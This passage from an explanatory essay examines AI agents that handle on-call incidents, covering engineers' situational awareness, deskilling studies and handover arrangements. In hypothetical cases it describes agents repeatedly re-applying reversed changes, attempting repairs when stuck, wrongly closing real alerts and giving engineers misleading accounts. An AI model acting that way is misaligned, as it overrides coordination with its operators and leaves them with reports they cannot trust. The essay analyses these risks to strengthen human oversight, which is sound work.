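Putting everyone in the same channel doesn't solve this. Reed quotes David Woods, one of the researchers who ran the experiment with nurses, as saying that technologists tend to mistake connecting people and data for coordinating them. Another reader of Hochstein's post describes how, without coordination, an agent can make a change, something else can reverse it because it looks like a fault, and the agent can make it again. At the shop, software that enforces standard settings could shrink the pools back to 20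 connections while the agent keeps enlarging them. An engineer who looked at the pools at minute 16 and again at minute 18 might see two different sizes and find that no person had changed them.

### What an agent can add

An agent can also leave an engineer better informed than they would be alone. When the monitoring software pages the engineer at minute 2, they are half asleep and can read one log at a time, whereas an agent can search many at once. This helps most with perception, which may be where people most need help. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* cites a study of pilots' errors in which 70.3% involved perceiving a situation wrongly and 20.3% involved misunderstanding it. On-call engineers may make a different mix of errors, since no alarm can show them which of a thousand graphs matters.

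Agents can also explain unfamiliar services. Chapman's argument is about engineers who used to know their systems well, but many people on call are responsible for services that another team wrote. Somebody who has never seen the payment code has no detailed mental model to lose. An agent can explain to that person in two minutes which services share the database, when they would otherwise have had to wake a colleague to find out. The same agent may leave the engineer who tuned the pools by hand last year with a less detailed mental model.

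Endsley suggests that an autopilot may make drivers' awareness more variable. It is sometimes better, because they have more time to look around, and sometimes worse, because they stop paying attention or can't tell what the autopilot is doing. On-call engineers' awareness could easily vary in a similar way, and a company that measured only the average would miss the incidents in which the agent's account did the most harm.

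A rough calculation shows how good the account has to be. Suppose an engineer who gets the page at minute 2 needs 20 minutes to understand an incident, and so understands it at minute 22. With the agent, the page comes at minute 14. A good account cuts the engineer's work to 5 minutes, so understanding comes at minute 19. A misleading one raises it to 30 minutes, because the engineer has to disprove it first, and understanding comes at minute 44. The average time with the agent is

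19 × share of good accounts + 44 × share of misleading accounts

This is below 22 minutes only if more than 88% of the accounts are good. That is a demanding standard, because the agent couldn't fix these incidents and probably diagnoses them less accurately than the rest. The calculation leaves out the incidents the agent fixes without waking anyone. Those could easily make the agent worthwhile overall, even if it makes the remaining incidents harder.

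### Pausing an incident to ask questions

A company could measure whether an agent improves or reduces awareness. Asking engineers whether they felt well informed wouldn't be enough, because people judge their own awareness badly. Aviation researchers usually measure awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, asking participants questions, and comparing their answers with what was happening in the simulation at that moment.

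The shop could stage the connection-pool incident on a test system. Half the engineers would take over from the agent at minute 14, while the other half would start at minute 2 without it. At minute 20, the shop would stop the incident, blank the screens, and ask questions about each of Endsley's levels. It might test perception by asking which services are failing and what the agent changed last, comprehension by asking why the order service can't reach the database, and projection by asking what will happen to payments if the engineer shrinks the pools. In some versions, the agent should give a misleading account, because otherwise the test would measure only how quickly engineers can absorb a correct one.

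Blanking the screens makes the questions partly a test of memory, which may be unfair to on-call engineers. An engineer who has forgotten the number of restarts can look it up in seconds, but a pilot near the ground may not have time to look. Questions about causes and consequences matter more because no dashboard shows the answers. The shop could also let engineers use their tools and time their answers.

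Freezing works only in a simulation. Asking questions during a real incident would add to the engineer's workload when the service was already failing. Less intrusive measures, such as eye tracking, are also less direct, because a person can look at something without taking it in. For on-call work, a company could record which graphs and logs an engineer opened before accepting the agent's diagnosis. These records would show if an engineer had accepted the diagnosis without opening any of them, and so without checking it, but they couldn't establish that an engineer who had opened several understood the incident.

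Endsley's levels may also be a poor description of how engineers think. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review of ways to measure awareness, calls them the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare. But *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that situational awareness came up in four of nine interviews with designers and researchers, while the navigators who use these systems never mentioned it or described their decisions in separate stages like these. A test built on the three levels could therefore miss something that experienced engineers rely on, such as a feeling that a graph looks wrong. It would be sensible to check whether engineers who score well also recover services faster.

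Such tests seem to be rare for operations agents. Bilal and colleagues searched for work published up to 28 August 2026 and found 28 studies that directly tested language models on operations tasks. None was mainly a long-term study of the people involved. Some of the 28 may still contain useful observations about engineers, companies may have run studies they haven't published, and newer work may have appeared since August.

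D'Antonio and Xie's study of on-call engineers comes fairly close to answering this question, but they didn't test what the engineers understood about the system at the beginning or the end.

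## Do engineers lose the skill to handle incidents themselves?

D'Antonio and Xie also didn't test whether the engineers got better or worse at handling incidents alone. The closest evidence on skill comes from pilots, doctors and programmers. An on-call engineer's skill has at least four parts, which may fade at different rates, and how much of this evidence applies depends on the part.

| Part of the skill | In the shop's connection-pool incident | If the engineer lacks it |
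|---|---|---|
| Commands and tools | Listing the database's open connections, or shrinking a pool | A runbook or a colleague can supply the command |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | Suspecting that each payment holds its connection too long, and checking | The engineer follows the first plausible explanation |
| Knowledge of this system | Knowing that payments and orders share a database | The engineer has no reason to suspect the right cause |
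| Leading a response | Calling in the payments team, and deciding when to stop diagnosing and roll back | People duplicate work or make conflicting changes |

Knowledge of the system speeds up diagnosis, but it becomes outdated when the system changes, such as when somebody moves a database. According to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and checks the likely cause directly, whereas a newcomer has to work from first principles.

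Experts and newcomers face different risks. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through long disuse. In principle it is easy to spot, because the person used to do better, and restoring the practice should reverse it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title term for a novice's failure to become skilled. This is harder to notice, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

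In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, Elizabeth applies both ideas to on-call work. She asks where people will build the intuition to handle unprecedented incidents if agents take the familiar ones and leave people only the unprecedented ones. The article comes from SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, and has no data on engineers, but her question is a good one.

### Five incidents a month, or one every two months

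Suppose eight engineers share 40 incidents a month, so each leads five. If an agent starts resolving 90% of them, four a month still need a person, and each engineer leads one every two months.

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents each engineer leads in a year | 60 | 6 |
| Time for a newcomer to lead 30 incidents | 6 months | 5 years |
| Chance that an engineer leads none in a quarter | Practically zero | About 20% |

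The last row assumes that the quarter's 12 remaining incidents fall on the eight engineers at random. This row matters because teams often use time on call to measure practice. Google's rule, for example, is at least one or two turns on call a quarter, regardless of how many incidents occur. Google also says that a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two people on call around the clock, which puts each engineer on call for one week a month. The engineers in this example therefore easily meet Google's rule, but in any quarter one or two of them would probably lead no incidents.

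The four incidents that remain will tend to be the harder ones. If the agent takes only easy incidents, each engineer still leads as many hard ones as before and loses practice only on easy ones. The damage to their skills therefore depends on how well easy incidents prepare them for hard ones.

Easy incidents probably help engineers most with practicing commands and learning the system. Even a dull incident makes an engineer open the dashboards and see what normal looks like. Easy incidents may help less with forming hypotheses, since an engineer who follows a runbook to restart a server doesn't need a hypothesis. They probably help least with leading a response, because one person can usually handle an easy incident alone. But if the AI agent also investigates the hard incidents first, engineers lose some practice at forming hypotheses there too.

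An engineer who spent five years in this job before the agent was deployed has led about 300 incidents. A newcomer who joins afterwards will lead 30 in their first five years, and most of those will be too difficult to learn the basics from.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation researchers have studied what happens to skills that people use less because of automation. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and recognising abnormal situations.

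Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who still flew constantly but let automation do much of the flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and took away different automated systems.

The pilots could still control the aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows which control movements to make. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they went off course in one of 48 assignments.

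The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen tuned the older radio equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to break off the landing, and six didn't fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Most of the mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next.

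Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed that an altimeter was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared it with the working altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

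This resembles an engineer who sees that checkout is slow and knows how to query the database, but doesn't test the obvious explanation before acting on it. It suggests that engineers are more at risk of losing the ability to form and test hypotheses than the ability to operate the tools. The parallel isn't exact, because typing a command is less like steering an aircraft than like recalling a procedure, which Mengelkoch's volunteers forgot quickly. Engineers may well forget commands quickly too, but that matters less because they can look up a command, and they can't look up which explanation to doubt.

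The study has no baseline or comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it doesn't show whether its 16 pilots were ever good at diagnosing a blocked sensor. More pilots wouldn't have solved this problem. A specialist quoted by Inside Science called the number of pilots reasonable, given how expensive such simulator work is.

One result does suggest that disuse weakens these skills. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep the skills by following what the automation is doing. But inattentive people may navigate badly whether or not they have used automation. If following along preserves the skill, an engineer who sleeps while the agent works is more likely to lose it than a pilot in the cockpit.

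### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that compared 795 of these examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

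Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so something other than the AI could have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. This last objection is weaker for advanced growths than for adenomas in general, because advanced growths are rarer and it takes more examinations to reveal a decline in their detection.

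A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling among 13 Norwegian endoscopists across 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
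|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The inexperienced ones found more with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything measurable from having the AI point out polyps.

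These results do not clearly contradict the Polish ones, because they are less precise than 5,013 examinations might suggest. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A true fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies, although they counted slightly different things. The Norwegian study followed each doctor for longer, which makes it somewhat more convincing, but some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

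Neither study provides much evidence about the effects of losing 90% of one's practice. The endoscopists still examined patients while the AI was running, and it only marked what they might have missed. They were like engineers whose agent highlights suspicious graphs. An engineer whose agent repairs the service on its own gets far less practice than the endoscopists did, so the Norwegian result would be poor grounds for reassurance.

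### Programmers who had help while learning

The evidence on learning a new skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

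The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that this group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding that the AI group scored lower.

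The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to incident response. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to make that comparison. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them.

Results also varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
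|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

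The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and were no slower. The lowest scores came from people who repeatedly had the AI debug for them, which is close to what an engineer does when an agent investigates first. But the groups were very small, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

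The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would have remembered months later. Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The results therefore apply to anyone using an unfamiliar tool, including an experienced on-call engineer whose company has just adopted a new database.

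Shen and Tamkin's participants used a chat assistant and still had to add the code to their programs themselves. Agents that edit code directly may leave people with less understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that changed their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features with only the chatbot, the students who had used the agent did little better than the other group, even though they started from better code.

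With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot. The gap in their knowledge showed only when they answered questions afterwards. A manager who judged a newcomer by incidents closed with an agent's help could similarly overestimate how much the newcomer had learned, and find out only when the agent failed.

### What has happened to debugging at work

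Studies of working developers are less alarming, but they mostly record what developers do rather than how well they could do it without AI. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they program with AI, they less often step through code with a debugger, read documentation or talk problems over with colleagues. They also said they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. Yet they reported practically no change in how much they find and fix bugs. They may be fixing as many bugs as before while doing less of the reasoning themselves.

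*Evolving with AI* (2026) used two years of logs from programming tools rather than people's memories. Debugging sessions held steady among AI users and declined among non-users. This is evidence against a collapse in how much AI users practice debugging, at least for the kind the logs record. But we can't tell from the logs whether the developer or the AI came up with the theory being tested.

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, gave ten engineers with no more than a year of full-time experience a debugging task and let them use the AI coding tool Cursor. They also interviewed ten senior engineers. On unfamiliar problems, the juniors often relied too heavily on the agent, or tried to correct its mistakes with little intuition. The seniors gave the agent narrower tasks and relied on instincts they had developed before AI. The study is small and doesn't follow anyone over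 time, but it raises the question of how the next generation of engineers will develop those instincts.

Working developers seem to keep checking AI output. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), most of the 119 practitioners surveyed described AI as a routine tool that made them more productive, and many said they still verified what it produced. These answers were self-reported, and the study did not test whether the checks would catch an error.

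None of this research measured operational skill before and after a team adopted an agent. Even testing D'Antonio and Xie's eight engineers might not have settled the question, because those engineers had also developed the service they were supporting. They could have kept their knowledge of the service by developing it, even if they had learned nothing from its incidents.

### The case for letting skills go

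Engineers have stopped needing many skills that once seemed essential, and few people regret it. If an agent can search a thousand logs in seconds, being able to write a clever log query by hand matters much less than it did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that experience with earlier technologies weighs heavily against the fear of lasting harm, because people usually became more capable with the tools, even where they became less capable without them.

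Knowledge kept in people's heads was never very safe either, because engineers forget, change teams and resign. Malik, who describes Microsoft's network agents, says that written playbooks preserve what only senior engineers used to know. They also make the quality of repairs depend less on who is on call and how tired that person is. People are more likely to notice that a playbook is out of date if the agent uses it every day.

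Real incidents may also be a poor way to learn. They come at random, often at night, and engineers under pressure focus more on restoring the service than on learning. They also learn some wrong lessons. Google warns that when an alert goes off for the fourth time in a week, and another team's system caused the first three, it is extremely tempting to assume the same cause again. An engineer who has restarted the payment service 50 times may have learned little else from those incidents. If so, engineers who handle 54 fewer incidents a year lose much less useful practice than it seems, and a few well-designed exercises could replace it.

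Agents can also teach engineers. An engineer can ask an agent, at any hour and without embarrassment, why it suspected the connection pool. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that teaches without being asked. It reads a coding agent's reasoning, picks a concept the developer may not know, and leaves a short question for the developer to answer when convenient. If the answer reveals a gap, the prototype writes a brief lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood. In the paper's example, an agent changes how a payment program retries failed messages, and the developer has to explain the idea behind the change. A version for on-call engineers could do the same the morning after an incident.

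These arguments are strongest for commands and tools. An engineer who has forgotten how to list open connections loses a minute or two looking it up in the runbook, provided the runbook is still available when the agent isn't. The arguments also hold fairly well for routine repairs that nobody needs to understand deeply.

The argument that AI can teach engineers depends on engineers making use of the teaching. Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested their prototype's effect on learning, and the inexperienced Norwegian doctors learned nothing measurable from a system that only pointed things out. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but scored below classmates who had never had the tutor once it was taken away. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the developers who questioned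 the AI's code did very well, but there were only two of them.

The incidents that reach a person are increasingly ones no playbook covers, and to handle them an engineer needs to know the system and form hypotheses. Because easy incidents can teach bad habits, it makes sense to replace them with better practice, but not to remove practice altogether. Experts can rely on past experience for a while, but newcomers have none, so the case for letting skills go is weakest for them.

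### When a loss does harm

Losing a skill harms a service only if somebody will need it, can't recover it in time, and has nobody else to turn to. Singh and colleagues' mathematical model of a firm and its workers separates an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Only reliability changes how often people have to step in, and so how often they need the skill. Engineers at the shop would take over less often if its agent started to handle database faults that it used to pass on, but not if it only learned to repair the payment service in one minute instead of five.

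In the model, companies may also neglect the workers who most need practice. When workers can't easily change jobs, a firm gains most by keeping its least skilled workers involved, because they have the most to learn. When workers can easily move, the firm may gain more by giving the practice to its more skilled workers, who value it most and might otherwise leave. Singh and colleagues derived this from assumptions, not from observation, but if it is right, competition for good engineers could leave newcomers with even less practice.

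A loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose the agent saves 10 minutes on each of the 36 incidents it resolves in a month, or 360 minutes. If out-of-practice engineers take 15 minutes longer on each of the other four, the service loses 60 minutes and still saves 300 overall. The gain disappears only if they take 90 minutes longer on each, or if a minute of a hard incident does six times as much harm as a minute of an easy one. That difference in harm is quite possible, because a hard incident may stop all payments while an easy one slows a few.

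That calculation covers only the incidents the agent hands over. Engineers also need skill to reject a wrong diagnosis, so losing it could do harm even while the agent is running normally. And if a regional cloud outage takes down the agent, engineers may face all kinds of incidents at once, including the easy ones they no longer practise handling.

A company could find out which skill losses matter by having engineers handle the same kinds of staged fault before it adopts an agent and then, with the agent switched off, every six months afterwards.

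| Part of the skill | Probably harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and tools | Engineers look up more commands but recover the service in time | They can't find the commands during an outage, or run them against the wrong system |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | They take a little longer to reach the right cause | They settle on a wrong cause without testing it |
| Knowledge of the system | They forget details that a current diagram would supply | They are confident about a dependency that no longer exists |
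| Leading a response | They need a checklist to get started | Nobody decides when to roll back |

Companies can't tell from ordinary records whether engineers are losing the skill to handle incidents themselves. An agent's logs would show a newcomer closing incidents quickly from the first week, but not whether the newcomer could do so without the agent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies can measure how people use AI far more easily than whether they are acquiring skills, and that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

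Repeated tests would reveal an expert's decline, but a newcomer might score badly every time and show no decline. The company would need to compare newcomers' results with a fixed standard, such as finding a fault like the slow query within 30 minutes without the agent. It could set that standard by testing its experienced engineers now, before they have gone years without regular practice.

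## Which arrangements keep engineers able to take over?

How hard it is to take over from an agent depends on the engineer's skill, what the agent is allowed to change, and when a person first hears about the problem. Companies and commentators favour three arrangements, which differ in the last two of these factors.

### Three ways to divide the work

Under the most cautious arrangements, a person approves every change. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala of the monitoring company OneUptime describes an agent that investigates a failing cluster while the engineer sleeps, opens a pull request with a fix, then pages the engineer to review and merge it. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, a question-and-answer session edited by Salter (2026), Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs is stricter and recommends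 read-only access during incidents, because any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too.

If the agent's proposal is wrong, the engineer at least starts with a system the agent hasn't touched. But the engineer first has to notice the error, possibly at 3 a.m. and after approving dozens of good proposals. Brandwine objects to routine approval for this reason. Dhandala's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so they probably couldn't judge a fix to that code in a few minutes.

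A second arrangement lets agents act alone, but only in a few reversible ways. Google wants the tools its agents use to be unable to take down production by themselves, whoever calls them, and wants to limit how often an agent can act. Routine repairs then finish in minutes without waking anyone. When the agent fails, the engineer takes over a changed system, but the agent can make only a few kinds of change, and the engineer can undo each one. This arrangement works worst for faults that the permitted actions can hide, such as the shop's memory leak, which a restart hides for most of a day.

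The boldest proposal makes agents the first responders. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that alert thresholds, dashboards and on-call rotations all exist to ration human attention. Because agents can investigate cheaply, Tane would run thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty, including checks for faint signals such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times. The agent would close false alarms with its reasoning attached. For a real fault, it would run an automatic repair or open a pull request for an engineer to accept or reject. It would page someone only when it was stuck, and would include the evidence it had gathered.

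The engineer, who has had little recent practice, then gets the hardest incidents after the agent has spent time on them. The worst case is an agent that is stuck and doesn't detect this. It may keep attempting repairs, as Hochstein fears, or close a real problem as a false alarm. Suppose the checks raise 2,000 issues a week, 20 of them real, and the agent wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. One real problem a week then goes unnoticed, although the extra checks may catch several that fifty checks would have missed.

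| Arrangement | What the engineer must do when the agent fails | Failure it handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every change | Spot the bad proposal, then diagnose an unaltered system | A plausible but wrong repair, proposed to a tired reviewer |
| Agents act alone within narrow limits | Work out what a few known actions did, and undo them if necessary | A fault that the permitted actions hide |
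| Agents respond first and page when stuck | Take over a hard incident late, using the agent's account of it | A fault the agent wrongly believes it has understood |

A company can combine these arrangements. Dhandala's agent responds first but still needs approval, and an agent that restarts servers on its own could notify an engineer as soon as it starts. Early notice may matter as much as limits on what the agent can do in keeping engineers able to take over.

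Engineers can stay in charge of an investigation and still mitigate incidents faster. In an A/B test at Google, on-call engineers who were given an AI-generated hypothesis with suggested checks took 10% less time on average to mitigate an incident than those who weren't. Google reported this figure itself, and it measures speed rather than understanding, but very few other claims about these tools are based on controlled comparisons on real incidents.

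### Drills with the agent switched off

A game day is a practice exercise in which a team handles a staged failure. Brent Chapman of Great Circle suggests one in which the AI tools are down and the team investigates a production problem by hand. He wants companies to treat agents as "useful but not required". Such a game day gives engineers some of the practice they lose when agents do the work, at a time when no customer is waiting.

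*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes a simulation by Uptime Labs and Rootly in which an engineer leads the response to an outage at an imaginary online shop, while language models play colleagues who ask questions in Slack. The engineer practises communication and coordination as well as diagnosis. Mckevitt (2026) argues in *What is Incident Rust?* that even experienced people lose fluency at leading major incidents if they haven't done it recently. Kalache works for Rootly and Mckevitt for Uptime Labs, so both have a commercial interest in simulations.

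Kalache doubts that engineers can learn enough by asking an agent to explain its work, and compares this to learning tennis by watching Serena Williams. Kalache bases this view on experience rather than measurement. Kalache co-founded a software school, and when Dropbox complained that the school's graduates were poor at troubleshooting, Kalache gave students broken systems to repair.

Google takes nearly the opposite view. It calls artificially preserving manual skills that don't scale "counterproductive", and expects engineers to design the agents' safety limits instead. That seems right for a task like diverting traffic by hand, but it is less convincing for diagnosis, because Google's AI Operator still escalates incidents when it can't find the cause. A good drill would therefore let engineers look up commands and spend their time choosing between explanations. Engineers should take turns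 leading, since otherwise the most experienced person will tend to solve every exercise.

Drills can take much of the time that an agent saves. Suppose the shop's agent resolves 36 routine incidents a month that would each have taken an engineer half an hour, saving 216 hours a year. If eight engineers each spend two hours a quarter in drills, and each quarter's scenario takes four hours to prepare, the drills take 80 hours a year. Holding them monthly would take 240 hours, more than the agent saves.

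### Pilots as a precedent

Aviation has the most developed system for keeping operators able to take over. According to Kalache, modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires captains to complete training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failure during take-off.

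The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) replaces fixed training hours with proficiency-based training and tests, which trainers derive from a detailed analysis of the job. On-call teams could easily copy this by testing engineers against a fixed standard instead of counting their drills or on-call weeks.

The FAA also encourages pilots to practise on ordinary flights by flying entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and by switching different combinations of automated systems on and off. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reports that the agency drafted new recommendations because of persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management". The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), is recommended practice.

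It is hard to say how much any of this helps. Recurrent training is compulsory, so researchers can't compare airline captains who get it with captains who don't, and accidents are too rare to reveal small differences. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study presumably had regular checks, yet many handled failed instruments badly. The FAA's complaint in 2022 also suggests that decades of training hadn't solved the problem.

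Kalache cites the crash of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 as a reason to rehearse. One engine's propeller stopped producing thrust shortly after take-off, and the crew misidentified the problem. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airline crews do rehearse engine failures, so the accident also shows that rehearsal doesn't guarantee the right response.

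### Manual work on ordinary days

Chapman recommends that engineers sometimes deploy software by hand at low-risk times, and regularly examine the infrastructure in more depth than the agent's dashboards allow. These practices mostly maintain their mental models of the system. For example, an engineer who deploys the payment service by hand has a reasonable chance of discovering that it now shares a database with the orders service. Nobody seems to have measured how much these practices improve later incident response.

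The shop could also give engineers some incidents that the agent would normally handle. If it randomly picked six minor ones a month during working hours, each engineer would lead 15 incidents a year instead of six. If engineers took ten minutes longer than the agent on each, customers would have an extra hour of degraded service a month. Engineers can also make mistakes the agent wouldn't, so nobody should practise on payments at the busiest time of day.

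These incidents could also serve as an experiment if the agent investigated them too, without acting or showing its diagnosis. The shop would then know how quickly and accurately people and the agent diagnose the same incidents, which Amazon's and Anthropic's figures don't show.

According to Palcuie, handling pages manually also gives engineers a strong reason to fix the underlying cause, because they don't want the same page again. That incentive weakens when an agent handles the pages.

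### Asking for the engineer's own hypothesis first

An engineer who has to think of a cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis may be less likely to anchor on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea and two similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

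Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
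| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions helped, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people to answer first over a 30-second wait. People also tended to trust and like a design less if it protected them better from the AI's mistakes.

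Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, which implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. Working back from the averages gives roughly 67% accuracy with forcing and 72% without in those cases, though that gap could be due to chance. At those rates, if the AI were wrong only a tenth of the time, overall accuracy would be slightly lower with forcing, at about 63% against 66%. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an on-call team, because accepting a harmful repair usually does more harm than delaying a good one.

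An on-call engineer could do the equivalent by looking at the graphs and writing one sentence about the likely cause before opening the agent's diagnosis. This might take a minute or two, which is too long when the repair is obvious and customers can't pay, but reasonable before a risky action or when the evidence conflicts. The step will fail if engineers enter the same guess every time, such as "database", just to get past it, so a team should read some of the answers.

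### A handover the engineer can check

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent's record of an investigation separate observed facts from inferences. Each fact should have a source and a time, each inference should have a stated uncertainty, and the agent should propose checks that would tell competing explanations apart. In the shop's connection-pool incident, the engineer paged at minute 14 might then have received this:

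| Part of the message | Contents |
|---|---|
| Actions taken | Restarted payments at minutes 3 and 7. Raised each connection pool from 20 to 40 at minute 10 |
| Observed | Each payment holds a connection for 3.6 seconds, up from 0.2 normally. All 500 database connections are in use. Orders began to fail at minute 13 |
| Inferred | Payments are probably using connections that orders need. The reason payments are slow is unknown |
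| Not yet checked | This afternoon's payment release, and which queries are slow |
| Agent's status | Stopped. It will change nothing until the engineer returns control |

The order of events now points to the pool change, and the engineer can start with the unchecked release. The last line prevents the engineer and the agent from working against each other. The message is also short. According to Long, checking an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes far more effort than judging how much to trust a colleague's brief remark.

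A model can still label a guess as a fact, so ordinary software should write the list of actions from its own logs, and each observation should link to the query that produced it. The evidence for such displays is indirect and mixed. Seeing the earlier steps helped volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues, but a display built by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made some people overconfident.

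Better messages help less if they arrive late. Google gives a read-only system called AI Alert about two minutes to gather evidence before an alert reaches the engineer. Palcuie suggests starting the agent when the page goes out, so that its findings are ready when the engineer gets to a computer 5 or 10 minutes later.

The shop could page at minute 7, when the first restart has failed, instead of minute 14. Assume as before that an engineer alone would understand the incident at minute 22, and that after a handover this takes 5 minutes with a good account and 30 with a misleading one. The average is then

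12 × share of good accounts + 37 × share of misleading accounts

This is below 22 minutes if more than 60% of the accounts are good, whereas paging at minute 14 required more than 88%. The agent's account would probably be less complete at minute 7, which offsets some of the gain. Earlier paging also wakes people for incidents the agent would have fixed on its second attempt. Six of those a month, half of them at night, would mean three more interrupted nights a month across the team.

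### Widening authority in stages, and taking it back

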